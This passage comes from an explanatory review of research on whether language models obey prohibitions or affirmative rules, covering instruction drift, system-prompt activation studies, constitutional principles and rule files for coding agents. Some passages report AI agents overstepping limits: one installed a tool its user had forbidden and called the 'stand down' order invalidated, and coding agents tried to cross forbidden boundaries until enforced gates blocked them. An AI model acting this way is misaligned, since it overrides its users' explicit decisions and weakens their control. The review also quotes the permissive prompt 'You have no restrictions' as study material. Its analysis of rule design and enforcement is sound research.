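| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
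| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with a fixed tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less reliably over a long conversation but keep following requirements. The table supports a narrower claim, because models kept following most of the five prohibitions, and compliance with all five should have declined if the negative form were the problem. Models broke the rule against bullet points most often, probably because bullet points are a natural way to set out an incident report. Qwen also failed on a requirement, the closing tag.

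Gamage acknowledges that the requirements had another advantage, because each reply that includes the incident number becomes an example for the next one. Leaving out bullet points sets a much less visible example, and one reply with them can encourage more. Visible signs of obedience can also mislead an overseer. Mistral, for example, kept including the incident number in reports that broke the rule on bullet points. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every 7 to 10 turns, depending on the model, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this.

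Evidence from programming tasks also suggests that whether a rule fits a model's default behavior matters more than whether it is worded as a prohibition. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, compared rules that matched models' defaults with rules that went against them. Models followed the matching rules at least 99% of the time but broke the conflicting rules in 10 to 100% of cases, mostly on web styling. The conflicting rules included both prohibitions, such as not using a standard Python queue, and requirements, such as using a particular styling system. Writing the rules in full sentences or as terse tags made no measurable difference. Some models stated a rule correctly in their plan and then broke it in their code, so they had evidently registered it.

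A model can also understand a prohibition and decide that something else outweighs it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose user had told it not to install a certain tool. It also had general instructions to be resourceful and improve the system. After the user forwarded an article that made the tool look useful, the agent installed it. When asked about this later, it wrote that the benefits were so high that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". This later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the decision, but it does mention the order, and wording the prohibition more clearly would probably not have helped.

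### Restrictive and permissive system prompts

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how such prompts change the activations in 17 models. In one comparison, they used restrictive safety prompts and a permissive one, "You have no restrictions". Both kinds seemed to affect the same layers to almost the same relative degree, with an average correlation of 0.997 across 14 models. In two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.998.

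The 0.997 correlation reflects how much each prompt changes each layer's activations, not what the change is, so it can't show that the models fail to tell a restriction from its removal. For each layer, Usama and Chang compared the activations with and without a system prompt, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). A score of 1 means that the tokens' activations keep the same arrangement relative to each other. Each prompt produces a curve with one score per layer, and 0.997 is the correlation between two such curves.

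Someone who walks five kilometres north and someone who walks five kilometres south have covered the same distance but ended up in different places. The mathematics of CKA works similarly. If X is the table of activations without the system prompt and E is the change the prompt makes, Usama and Chang show that for small changes

1 − CKA ≤ about 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖

where ‖E‖ is the overall size of the change. Replacing E with −E leaves this limit the same, because squaring removes the sign. A restrictive prompt that pushed the activations one way and a permissive prompt that pushed them equally far the other way would therefore get almost identical scores. This may well be what happens. Usama and Chang themselves suggest that both prompts act along a single direction that controls refusal, and along such a direction one prompt could make refusal more likely and the other less.

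A correlation between curves also ignores the size of the changes. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 in three layers correlate perfectly with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, although the changes in the second set are ten times as large.

Two further experiments in the paper don't settle whether the models treat the prompts alike. In one, a classifier identified the type of system prompt from the activations with 98% accuracy, but it only had to tell safety prompts from other types, such as personas and formats, and the permissive prompt counted as a safety prompt. The other tested whether the affected layers influence the output, but it used ten coding questions rather than requests that a model might refuse. Comparing how often the models refuse harmful requests under each prompt would answer the question.

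The paper shows that safety prompts change the activations less than many other prompts do. They had a clear effect in about 7% of layers, compared with 50% for persona prompts. But a small change can be enough for a rule that matters only when someone makes a harmful request.

### Positive and negative principles

Rules about qualities appear mostly in constitutions, the lists of principles that some developers use to train models. Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI in 2022, in which a language model uses these principles to choose between possible replies, and its choices become training data. A principle can be positive ("Choose the response that is most reliable") or negative ("Choose the response that is least unreliable").

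In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama-3-8B apply each of 185 principles from earlier research to 1,800 conversations, and measured how often it picked the reply that people had preferred. The average was 58%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Positively worded principles matched people's preferences more often (odds ratio 1.27).

The 27% is an increase in the odds of matching the human choice, although it is explained in the paper as an increase in the chance. If negative principles match 55% of human choices, their odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a probability of 61%, so the advantage of positive principles is about 6 percentage points. In the same paper, principles about behaviour did better than principles about traits, but only by about 1 point.

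The wording may not explain even those 6 points. Kyrychenko and colleagues labelled existing principles as positive or negative rather than wording each one both ways, so the two groups also differ in subject. Principles against giving financial advice and against claiming a relationship with the user were among those with the lowest scores. In a conversation about cooking, such a principle gives the model no reason to prefer either reply, so its score will be close to 50% however it is worded.

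Training gave the opposite result. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's published constitution of 58 principles, then had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare its replies with those of the original model, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. Subject matter is again a likely cause, because the training conversations were about avoiding harm, and the negative principles named specific faults, such as aggression, while many of the positive ones were as broad as putting humanity first. The two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows how rewording a principle would affect a model.

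### Rewriting rules affirmatively

Prompt writers are often advised to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. When a rule forbids a word, this can keep the word out of the prompt. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with an instruction such as "Use only general geographic terms", and expects this to help when naming the word makes the model more likely to say it, as happened in 27% of the failures in the study. It would probably help less with the rest, where the natural answer was already very likely. Rana did not test these rewordings.

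An affirmative rule can also settle questions of scope, and the model doesn't have to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. But some prohibitions are much easier to rewrite as affirmative rules than others.

| Prohibition | Affirmative version | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use bullet points. | Write in full paragraphs. | Keeps nearly the same meaning |
| Do not delete files that are not backed up. | Before deleting a file, confirm that it has a backup. | Adds a check and makes the scope clear |
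| Do not insult the user. | Be warm and polite. | Asks for more than the original |
| Never reveal the customer's address. | Keep the customer's address private. | Moves the negation into "private" |

"Insulting" and "warm" are contraries rather than contradictories, since a reply can be neither, so the affirmative version of the rule about insults rules out many acceptable replies. The rule about the address has no short affirmative form. "Private" still means that the model must not reveal the address, and a version without any hidden negation would have to list everything the model is allowed to say. Most security rules have the same problem because they exclude a few things and allow everything else. "Only" doesn't avoid the problem either, since "Edit only this file" means "Do not edit any other file".

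An affirmative rule can also be hard to follow if it goes against a habit. A model that drifts back to bullet points after being told not to use them might do the same after "Write in full paragraphs". To compare the two wordings fairly, researchers could write a few dozen rules as both prohibitions and affirmative instructions, keeping the meaning the same, and count violations over conversations of different lengths.

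### The case for prohibitions

The strongest results in favour of prohibitions come from coding agents. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules files that developers add to a project to guide an agent. Every rule that on its own improved the agent's work was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that harmed it was a positive instruction, such as "follow code style". This may be because a prohibition keeps the agent from doing unnecessary work, while a positive instruction gives it more to do.

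The study measured how many programming tasks the agent completed, not how often it obeyed the rules. On a subset of the tasks, randomly chosen rules and rules selected by experts each raised the success rate by 13.8 percentage points, so some of the benefit may come from having any rules at all. The study is still evidence against a general policy of turning every "do not" into a "do".

A prohibition also lets its writer rule out one specific action without dictating how to do the rest of the job, and it often makes violations easy to recognize. For example, "Do not send customer data to outside addresses" is easier to audit than "Handle customer data responsibly".

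Developers can combine the two forms. *AgentGuard* (2026) turns past mistakes by coding agents into rules that state when they apply, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead and at which stage of the work. In this format, the rule about backups might apply whenever an agent is about to delete a file without a confirmed backup. It would forbid the deletion unless the user has approved it for that file, and tell the agent to make a backup first. This keeps the boundary clear, defines when the rule applies and gives the agent a way to continue.

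No wording guarantees obedience, so a prohibition on a dangerous action needs support from software. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents given only written guidelines overstepped in several ways more often than agents given none. The guidelines called for careful, limited edits, but the agents had only broad, general-purpose tools. Combining the guidelines with narrower tools worked better. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in 5 of 90 steps protected by an enforced gate, and the gate blocked all five attempts. At three of the boundaries, a setup error left the gate on in runs that were meant to go without it, so the study doesn't show how well the written rules alone would have worked there.

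A gate doesn't depend on whether the model handles "not" correctly, because it checks the action. It works for prohibitions on acts a program can recognize, such as deleting files or sending data. It can't enforce a rule against being condescending, so rules about qualities like this still depend on training, wording and someone reading the replies.
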